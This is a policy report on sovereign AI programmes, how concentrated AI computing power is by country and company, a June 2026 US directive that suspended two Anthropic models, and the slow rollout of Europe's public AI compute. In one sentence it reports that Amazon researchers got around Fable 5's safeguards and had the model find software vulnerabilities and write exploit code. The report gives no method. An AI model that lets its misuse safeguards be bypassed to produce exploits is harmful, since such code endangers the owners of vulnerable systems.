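# Sovereign AI programmes and the concentration of computing power and researchers at the AI frontier

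## What sovereign AI programmes are and why governments started them

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort, with substantial public money, to build AI computing power, models or data under national or shared control. Governments in Europe, the Gulf, East Asia and elsewhere have started well over a hundred since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They are reacting to the concentration of AI in a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, that train the most capable models. About 90% of the computing power for developing and running such models is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index updated in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most of the money in sovereign programmes comes from middle powers, which are countries other than those two that have real AI resources but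 no developer at the frontier. Some middle powers now pool their efforts, including seven European states that launched a joint laboratory with the European Commission in December 2026.

### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few companies that train such models are the leading developers. Their main expense is compute, the computing power provided by accelerators. Accelerators are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs.

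To train a model, the developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through the accelerators and, at every step, slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. No single accelerator can hold a frontier model or process the data in a reasonable time, so the developer divides the work among thousands of them. They must constantly exchange results, and one slow connection holds up all the others. The leading developers therefore put their accelerators into a few very large clusters with fast links, at sites with enough electricity to run them for months. Researchers choose the model's design and data, and they use a good deal of compute on experiments before the main training run starts.

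In South Korea, for example, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to CNAS, the main training phase took about 73 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, later increased to 1,536. The run therefore used roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, which is well below the scale of frontier training.

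Inference means running the finished model for its users. Its cost grows with use, whereas training is a large one-time cost. Chips used for inference can also be spread out much more easily than chips used for training, because a small group of them can process a request without waiting for the rest. Ten clusters of 10,000 accelerators in ten countries can serve users about as well as one cluster of 100,000, but they cannot easily train the same model.

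The cost of staying at the frontier also rises quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that it grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which compounds to between 8 and 43 times over three years. If the trend holds, a government that budgets for a frontier training run today and switches on its machines three years later will be able to pay for only a small part of one.

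### Counting the programmes

"Sovereign AI" is a loose label, and companies like to attach it to ordinary cloud contracts. The rules that CNAS set down for its index are a useful filter. In the methodology memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project has to meet all of these conditions:

- **Material government support.** There must be a document, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and also a real contribution, such as public funding, a state-owned company's investment, land, tax credits or time on public machines. A minister's endorsement is not enough.
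- **Sovereign intent.** The project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for national security, the economy, or language and culture.
- **Substantive deployment.** Where the budget is public, the government must put in at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Computing infrastructure must stand in the country or its region.

CNAS counts only projects that began on or after 1 December 2022, plus older facilities that received AI upgrades after that date. It leaves out the United States, China, and governments that only buy ready-made commercial AI, so a country that chooses to rent access and spend its money elsewhere hardly appears in the figures.

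The CNAS (2026) index lists 185 sovereign AI projects, with data to June 2026. Infrastructure projects make up 59% of them and are mostly data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give local users time on them. Models make up 32% and data 9%. The pace has picked up, with 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, together half of the total. However, 40% of the countries in the index back just one project.

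Investment is far more concentrated among a few countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars.

The main problem with these spending figures, as CNAS itself warns, is that they combine announced roadmaps, signals of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not consistently distinguish them. A government that announces large plans but builds slowly will therefore rank above one that announces less and builds faster. Projects with no public budget, such as A.X K1, can be listed if other evidence shows their scale, but they add nothing to the totals.

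Neither the number of projects nor their budgets show how much compute they provide. A €25 million extension to a French supercomputer in Montpellier, with 112 AMD accelerators, counts as one project, and so does Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators. The Abu Dhabi budget comes to almost $900,000 per accelerator, many times the price of such a chip, so most of the money presumably goes to other things. The index is good evidence that many governments want sovereign AI, but weak evidence of how much of it any of them has.

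### Four motives

CNAS groups the reasons that governments give under security, economy, culture and autonomy.

Security can mean keeping sensitive government data inside a territory. That is one stated purpose of Abu Dhabi's cloud, which the American company Oracle runs on machines inside the emirate. Security can also mean assured access to AI for defence and intelligence work.

The economic motive is clear in 1HealthAI, a $97 million project in Galicia, in north-western Spain. The Spanish state, the regional government and the European Union's supercomputing body are paying for a supercomputer devoted to health, with free support for companies and research centres in fields from pharmaceuticals to farming.

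A.X K1 is the clearest case of the cultural motive. Its developers built it around Korean language and customs, which foreign developers have less reason to get right. They also wanted to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models", which is the fourth motive, autonomy. France puts autonomy first, and an official document on its AI plans presents three national supercomputers as strengthening the country's "strategic autonomy".

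These motives overlap but require different measures. A government concerned about language can adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, for a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. One concerned about data can rent a foreign company's machines, provided they are within its borders. Autonomy is much harder to achieve, since most sovereign projects still run on American chips. Until the summer of 2026, it was also the most hypothetical of the four motives, because no government had yet cut off its allies from a frontier model already on the market.

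### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the company received a directive from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model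 find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same, but it complied. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The letter treated remote access as something the Commerce Department could license, which was a new legal step. Commerce had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology itself, is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. Advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 say so, and companies relied on them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. The underlying difficulty, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's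 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that the trained parameters never leave American territory and only access crosses the border. This is also a weakness for foreign customers, who hold nothing that would keep working after the supplier stops the service.

Europeans reacted within days. On 14 June a European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that politicians who agree on little else, among them Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, amplified calls for AI sovereignty.

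G7 leaders, meeting that week at Evian in France, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, a way around the restrictions. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Reuters). He also called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington (The National, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was milder still and said that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest. Later in the month Austria asked the Commission to consider hosting Anthropic inside the European Union (The News International,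 2026, *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty*). These leaders mostly wanted the American models back, and a European replacement was their second priority, as insurance.

Access returned in stages, first for Americans. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. A source told Reuters that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick kept the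 right to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The wait for Mythos 5 was longer. Even after 30 June, only approved American organisations could use it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only after months of negotiation, and without access to the newer version 5.1. By mid-October the US government had a broader framework for frontier models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

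The direct harm from the episode was probably modest, since the two models had been out for only three days, so few users can have come to depend on them, and older models kept running. The precedent matters more. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, regardless of alliances, and after June that is hard to dispute.

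The sovereign AI movement began before the directive, though the directive gave its supporters a concrete example to cite. At least 144 of the 185 projects in the CNAS index date from before 2026. The European Commission published its own technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the letter, with a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, as Fortune (2026) reported.

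The case also supports weaker conclusions than some people who cite it suppose. No public data centre in Galicia or Abu Dhabi could have brought Fable 5 back, because nobody outside Anthropic had the parameters. Such a centre could have run an open-weight model in the meantime, which would have been a useful but not equivalent substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that most states can gain control over inference, data and AI deployment, but that only a handful can train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

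### Three questions about any programme

The common question of whether sovereign AI "works" combines at least three questions, and a programme can do well on one and fail the others.

The first question is whether a programme gives its country useful AI. A Korean model that handles Korean paperwork well, or a cloud that keeps a ministry's files in the country, may be worth its cost even if it has no effect on leading developers.

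The second is whether it reduces concentration, which depends on shares. A country's compute share is its compute divided by the world total. Dilution is a fall in the leading developers' share of compute or researchers, and it can happen even while they gain more of both. A country's share can also fall when it doubles its compute, if the leading developers triple theirs.

The third is whether a programme changes the frontier trajectory, meaning the pace and direction of progress at the frontier and who leads it. A programme could dilute the leading developers' share of computing power without changing the trajectory, for example if its accelerators were spread across many separate clusters and used to run inference for hospitals and tax offices. A small laboratory that found a much better training method might change the trajectory with a very small share of computing power.

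Governments mostly justify their spending with the first question, and many programmes are easy to defend on it. Whether sovereign AI does anything to reduce the concentration that prompted it depends on the answers to the second and third.

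## How concentrated compute is and what would dilute it

Most published figures on the concentration of AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on chips, data centres and models. The 90% that CNAS gives for the United States and China together is also based on an Epoch estimate, from mid-2025. That estimate is rougher than a single percentage makes it look, and Epoch has since published better ones.

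### Shares by country

For the 2025 estimate, Epoch's researchers searched training reports, news articles, press releases and the web for GPU clusters and added up their performance by country. The United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that argues for a joint AI programme of middle powers, gives the European Union's share as about 5%.

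Epoch AI acknowledges that the clusters in this dataset provided only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. Its researchers think the sample is broadly representative, but owners who publicise their machines are more likely to appear in it. For that reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

In October 2026 Epoch AI released estimates that avoid much of this problem. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where most of them go next, and Epoch adds the chips that China makes for itself. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), citing the release in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the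 world's AI chips, but its chips are less powerful on average.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes both smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent remotely. It puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Even the top of that range would be less than a quarter of the world total, so the American lead doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

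That leaves about 18% for all other countries, which looks better for them than the 2025 figures did. But some of that 18% belongs to American companies that build data centres abroad. An American company's data centre in Spain raises Spain's share but gives the Spanish government limited control over who uses the chips.

### Shares by owner and user

Epoch AI estimates from company disclosures and analysts' reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents.

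Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for differences in memory or in the links between chips, which can matter a great deal in practice.

Many of the companies that train frontier models own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, mostly from the five large owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably over a million, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three companies and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Other uses included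 social media recommendation and advertising systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models.

These tentative estimates suggest that the large owners could move a lot of compute to frontier work without buying more chips. Developers can also quickly rent compute from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

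### Three measures of concentration

If n groups have compute c₁ to cₙ, the compute share of group i is

sᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of all the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, is 1 if one group has all the compute and 1/n if n groups have equal amounts. With the 2025 country shares of 75%, 15% and 5%, it is about 0.59, which is more concentrated than if two countries each held half. The index for owners is much lower. If Google has 25%, Meta 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split another 36% evenly, these five contribute about 0.12, and the many smaller owners add little. Eight equal owners would give roughly the same index.

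Compute is therefore far more concentrated by country than by company. A foreign customer can choose among several American suppliers, but they are all subject to the same government. Competition among them would not have protected anyone from the June 2026 directive.

The Herfindahl index can also fall without any benefit to middle powers. If China's share doubled to 30% and the United States' share fell by the same 15 percentage points, the index would drop from 0.59 to 0.45 while every other country's share stayed the same.

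Neither measure shows whether a group could train a frontier model. For that, the size of the largest single cluster it can use for one training run is more informative. If the group has access to m clusters with compute k₁ to kₘ, the measure is

L = max(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ)

Ownership is not necessary, since a developer can rent a cluster, but it must have enough of the cluster to itself for months.

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has 1.019 million. These figures are upper limits for a single training run, because Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre even if no network connects them.

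China ranks second in total compute but had only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and may reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page.

For comparison, Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 GPUs. If each is equivalent to roughly one H100 and both machines work equally efficiently, a run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for three months would take Jupiter about 15 years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

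### Why scattered sites do not simply add up

Middle powers could respond by pooling their machines. Abecassis and colleagues think that Europe and other middle powers could probably produce frontier models in the next few years if they coordinated their existing and planned capacity, though staying at the frontier would take much more investment. That conclusion depends heavily on whether machines in different countries can work on one training run.

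Developers divide training among chips in two main ways. They can split the model so that each chip holds some of the parameters. The chips then have to exchange results many times within every training step, which is practical only over very short, fast links. Developers can also give several groups of chips a complete copy of the model each and train each copy on different data. At the end of a step, the groups combine their corrections and update all the copies. This method suits distant sites better, but each site needs enough chips to run a whole copy.

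Training one model across two countries is slow if the sites must exchange corrections to its parameters at every step. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, so at two bytes per correction, a full set is about a terabyte. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second line between the countries would take about 83 seconds. A training step typically takes from a few seconds to a few tens of seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

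Engineers can pay for faster lines, compress the corrections, or exchange them less often. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites combine their work only after every hundred steps, they calculate for about 17 minutes and then spend 83 seconds sending, which is tolerable. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different data. Combining them loses some of what each has learned, and the loss tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges.

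The largest claim for linking distant data centres comes from China. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a company that sells data-centre services, describes a network that opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That would be remarkable for one large training run across all 40 cities, but much less so if the network sends separate jobs to whichever site has free chips. Until someone trains a frontier model over such a network, the figure is weak evidence that distance no longer matters.

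Europe has a more modest effort. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a collaboration between GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol. They plan to work on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. The essay presents this mainly as a way for national centres to contribute while keeping control of their data and machines. It would remove one political obstacle to pooling compute, but it would not speed up the network connections between sites.

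A training run shared between national computing centres also faces practical difficulties that no algorithm solves. The centres buy different chips at different times, and other users have reserved hours on their machines. A shared run needs all the machines at once for months, and when the sites work in step, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest.

Scattered compute can still be pooled for other kinds of work. Besides serving users, the sites can run separate experiments, test models or generate training data with little communication between them. They can also help with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Much of the computation is inference to generate the attempts, which distant sites can run before sending back the results. A group of middle powers could therefore put its main training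 run on one large cluster and use the smaller national machines for most other work. The members would still have to agree on which country hosts the large cluster.

### When a group's share rises

Suppose a group has compute c and everyone else together has R, so that the group's share is c / (c + R). Over some period the group's compute grows by a factor g and everyone else's by a factor r. The new share is

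gc / (gc + rR) = 1 / (1 + (r/g) × (R/c))

If a group has compute c and everyone else has R, the group's share is 1 / (1 + R/c). If the group's compute then grows by a factor of g and everyone else's by a factor of r, its share rises exactly when g is greater than r, which is the dilution condition. The number of chips the group adds matters only in proportion to what it already has.

Abecassis and colleagues put computing power in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. Those other G7 countries had 5.7% of the combined total. Suppose they add 500,000, which multiplies their compute by 7.3. If the United States and China add nothing, the other G7 countries' share rises to 30.7%. If the United States and China quadruple their compute before the new chips are running, that share rises only to about 10%, and if they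 increase it tenfold in that time, the share falls to about 4%.

The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. At that rate, the others' compute quadruples in about 17 months and grows tenfold in about 29. The group in the example therefore has about 25 months to get its 500,000 running before its share is back at 5.7%.

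Even this is a large overestimate, because the October 2025 figures cover only a sample. They add up to 1.39 million H100-equivalents, whereas chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of that year. If the G7 countries other than the United States had 5.7% of the 20 million, they started with about 1.14 million, and an extra 500,000 would multiply their compute by only 1.44. The table shows the difference, assuming the group adds nothing else.

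| Growth of everyone else's compute | Time needed at 2.6-fold a year | Group's share, October 2025 sample | Group's share, scaled to 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| 2.6-fold | 12 months | 14.5% | 3.2% |
| 4-fold | 17 months | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| 10-fold | 29 months | 4.2% | 0.9% |

On the scaled figures, the group's share would return to its starting level in less than five months. The sample exaggerates the effect of a given number of chips, so the true effect of a planned purchase is likely to be several times smaller than an estimate based on the sample.

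Converting to H100-equivalents helps the group a little, because newer chips count for more than one. If a plan for 500,000 accelerators, about as many as five European gigafactories would hold, used Nvidia's GB200 chips, it would provide about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's cluster data. The group's share would then reach about 11% if the others added no compute, and the group would have between nine and ten months instead of five.

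But everyone else buys newer chips too, and the 2.6-fold annual growth in total compute already includes them. Once a public machine is running, its rated compute stays fixed while the world total grows. The machine may become outdated even faster than this measure suggests, because the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year that total compute grew 2.6-fold.

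Public computing has already lost ground to private computing. Epoch AI found that the compute of public-sector clusters grew 1.8-fold a year while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold, and that the private share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In May 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan at an American government laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*.

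Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws on a database of existing and announced data centres, including private ones. It projects that European capacity will grow about tenfold, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. But Europe's share of world compute would rise only from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031.

Leading developers gain share when their compute grows faster than the world's. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the world. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

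Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest single cluster has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A gigafactory with 100,000 GB200 chips would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, close to the record in the first half of 2025. It would be a sixth the size of Colossus 2 today and, if the trend continues, about a twentieth the size of the largest cluster a year from now.

### What the largest companies spend

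Growth at this rate is expensive. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to an October 2026 article in Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Some of that combined $740 billion or so pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the recent increase is for AI. Epoch AI expected the whole industry's spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026.

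Public programmes are tiny beside the four companies' spending. Abecassis and colleagues value the European Union's commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, which the companies spend in less than two weeks. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud, one of the larger single projects in the CNAS index, equals less than two days of their spending, and the disclosed total for a typical country outside the top ten equals only hours. These comparisons understate the gap, because public budgets usually cover several years.

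A better benchmark is the cost of keeping a share constant. When the world's compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of the total at the end of that year was added during it. A group's share of the total therefore soon approaches its share of recent purchases. To keep a 5.7% share, the G7 countries other than the United States would have to make about 5.7% of the industry's spending. That is about $57 billion a year at the 2026 rate, and the amount would rise each year after that.

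Private data centres count towards a country's share of computing power, so governments do not have to pay for all of it themselves. A subsidy or fast grid connection that attracts private investment can therefore raise that share more than a public supercomputer of the same cost, although the government gets less control over the machines.

Money may not be enough to dilute the concentration of compute. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast anyone can add compute, because new chip factories take years to build. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. When chips are this scarce, every chip that a middle power obtains is one fewer for the leading developers, which makes dilution slightly easier. But scarcity also gives more leverage to the United States,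 which controls exports of the best chips and has reasons to favour its own companies.

Middle powers are probably most likely to gain share if the leaders slow down. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page notes that by June 2026 the capital spending of the five large owners was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They therefore need more and more outside finance to keep growing. If everyone else's compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scaled example would keep the group above its starting share for about 11 months instead of less than five.

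## Europe's public compute, from announcement to machine time

Most of the public AI compute that European governments have announced does not exist yet, and a chip counts towards a country's compute share only once it is running. A scheme normally passes through seven stages: a pledge, a legal basis, a committed budget, a consortium to build the machine, a site with enough power, installed chips and, finally, machine time for users. Journalists tend to report a scheme's size at the pledge stage, when the money behind it may be a small part of the sum announced.

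Most European schemes run through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), in which the European Union and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. EuroHPC began with machines for science, then added AI Factories, centres that give companies and researchers AI hardware and expert help. It is now looking for consortia to build AI gigafactories, which are mainly private data centres with public support. Separately, 19 states are preparing a joint industrial project called IPCEI-AI.

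| Scheme | Stage in December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter (Germany) and Alice Recoque (France) | Deployed, with hours available through access calls | – |
| 19 AI Factories | Hours available on existing machines, some new machines still to come | Delivery of new hardware |
| Gigafactories: three large sites | First-phase EU budget committed, bidding closed on 3 December | Choice of consortia |
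| Gigafactories: four medium sites | First-phase EU budget committed, some national money outstanding, bidding open until 4 February 2027 | National budgets, then bids |
| Gigafactories: expansion to full size | Pledge | EU budget for 2028–2034 |
| IPCEI-AI | In preparation | National funding and EU approval |

### Time on the existing machines

By July 2026 EuroHPC had deployed 12 supercomputers, including Jupiter and Alice Recoque, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). These two are Europe's first exascale systems, meaning each can do at least a billion billion calculations a second.

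Jupiter has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, which provide about 210 million chip-hours a year if they run without interruption. Training South Korea's A.X K1 took 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours on somewhat newer chips. Jupiter could therefore complete a run of that size in three to five days if one user had the whole machine. Users normally get much less. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time through access calls, and AI projects compete with other sciences for the same hours.

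The AI Factories mostly serve start-ups and small firms, which get free support. Briefing slides from EuroHPC JU put the investment at €2.6 billion for 19 factories in 16 countries and 13 "antennas", smaller centres that connect local users to a factory elsewhere. That averages less than €140 million per factory, including spending on the antennas. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) offered another €25 million for work that included coordinating all these centres.

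*Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* (Faye, 2026) reports that one factory, HammerHAI in Stuttgart, was still waiting for its new Nvidia-based machine in November 2026 and was serving customers on older systems. The new machine will draw about 700 kilowatts, less than a two-hundredth of what a large gigafactory must eventually be able to supply. Bastian Koller, who manages the Stuttgart computing centre, wants customers to be able to move to a large commercial cloud and back. That is sensible help for a small firm, but it may also mean that the most successful customers end up on American clouds.

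### From InvestAI to the call for bids

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the gigafactory pledge in February 2025 as part of the InvestAI initiative. The plan was to mobilise €20 billion from private investors, the EU, the European Investment Bank and national budgets, according to the European Commission. An informal call for ideas drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. The trade site Renewable Energy Industry reports 76 proposals and puts their combined investment at more than €230 billion, but these were expressions of interest that did not commit anyone to invest.

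EuroHPC then needed a wider legal mandate, which EU governments approved on 9 December 2025 (Agence Europe, *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*). The resulting law, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026), took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The call for bids was also delayed. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU scheduled it for the last quarter of that year, and in a later set of answers, for February 2026 or later. It opened on 30 July 2026, almost a year and a half after the pledge.

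By then 18 member states had signed an agreement to buy compute time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are competing for the three large sites, and the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland for the four medium ones. Eight other states would contribute to the medium sites.

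EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require a medium site to open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to at least 75,000, and a large site to open with at least 40,000 and grow to at least 100,000. Several press reports describe at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips per site, which would be considerably more computing power, because 100,000 H100-equivalents is only about 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A large site that just met the final minimum would have about a fifteenth of the compute of Colossus 2, and all seven sites together would have about 40%.

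Consortia may build more than the minimum, and the power requirements suggest that some will. EuroHPC JU estimates that the 40,000 H100-equivalents at a new large site will need 20 to 50 megawatts. At those rates, the 150 megawatts required after expansion could run 120,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Bidding has gone slowly. In October EuroHPC moved the first deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids means little on its own, since bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. The next delay is more worrying, because some governments still had not settled their contributions three months into the call. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures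 and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Regulation 2026/150 requires states to make those commitments before the call opens, although EuroHPC had planned to accept provisional ones from states with unfinished budgets.

Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December, and EuroHPC's page for the call names no bidders. Several consortia had made their plans public earlier:

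- Portugal's bid centres on the port of Sines, which has undersea cables and power. A state development bank is steering it. German investors are interested but worry about bureaucracy, the head of the Luso-German chamber of commerce told a newspaper, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).
- Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage company Skeleton are preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid, reports Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.
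- Romania has a Black Sea consortium without a clear industrial leader, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Romania is also missing from the 18 signatories, so the consortium has no national commitment to draw on.

EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to open. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. The medium sites will probably open later, because their bids are due two months after those for the large ones. On 30 November the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The first gigafactories would open around the end of that period.

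### What the €30 billion counts

The published sums for the gigafactories look inconsistent mainly because they refer to different stages and different payers.

| Sum | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | EU purchases of compute time in the first phase | Firm |
| €2 billion | EU and national purchases in the first phase | Firm once all the states have committed |
| €10 billion | EU and national purchases in both phases | €8 billion depends on future budgets |
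| €20 billion | Private investment | Expected |
| €30 billion | Public purchases plus private investment | Mostly not committed |
| €4–5 billion | Minimum cost of one site | Estimate |

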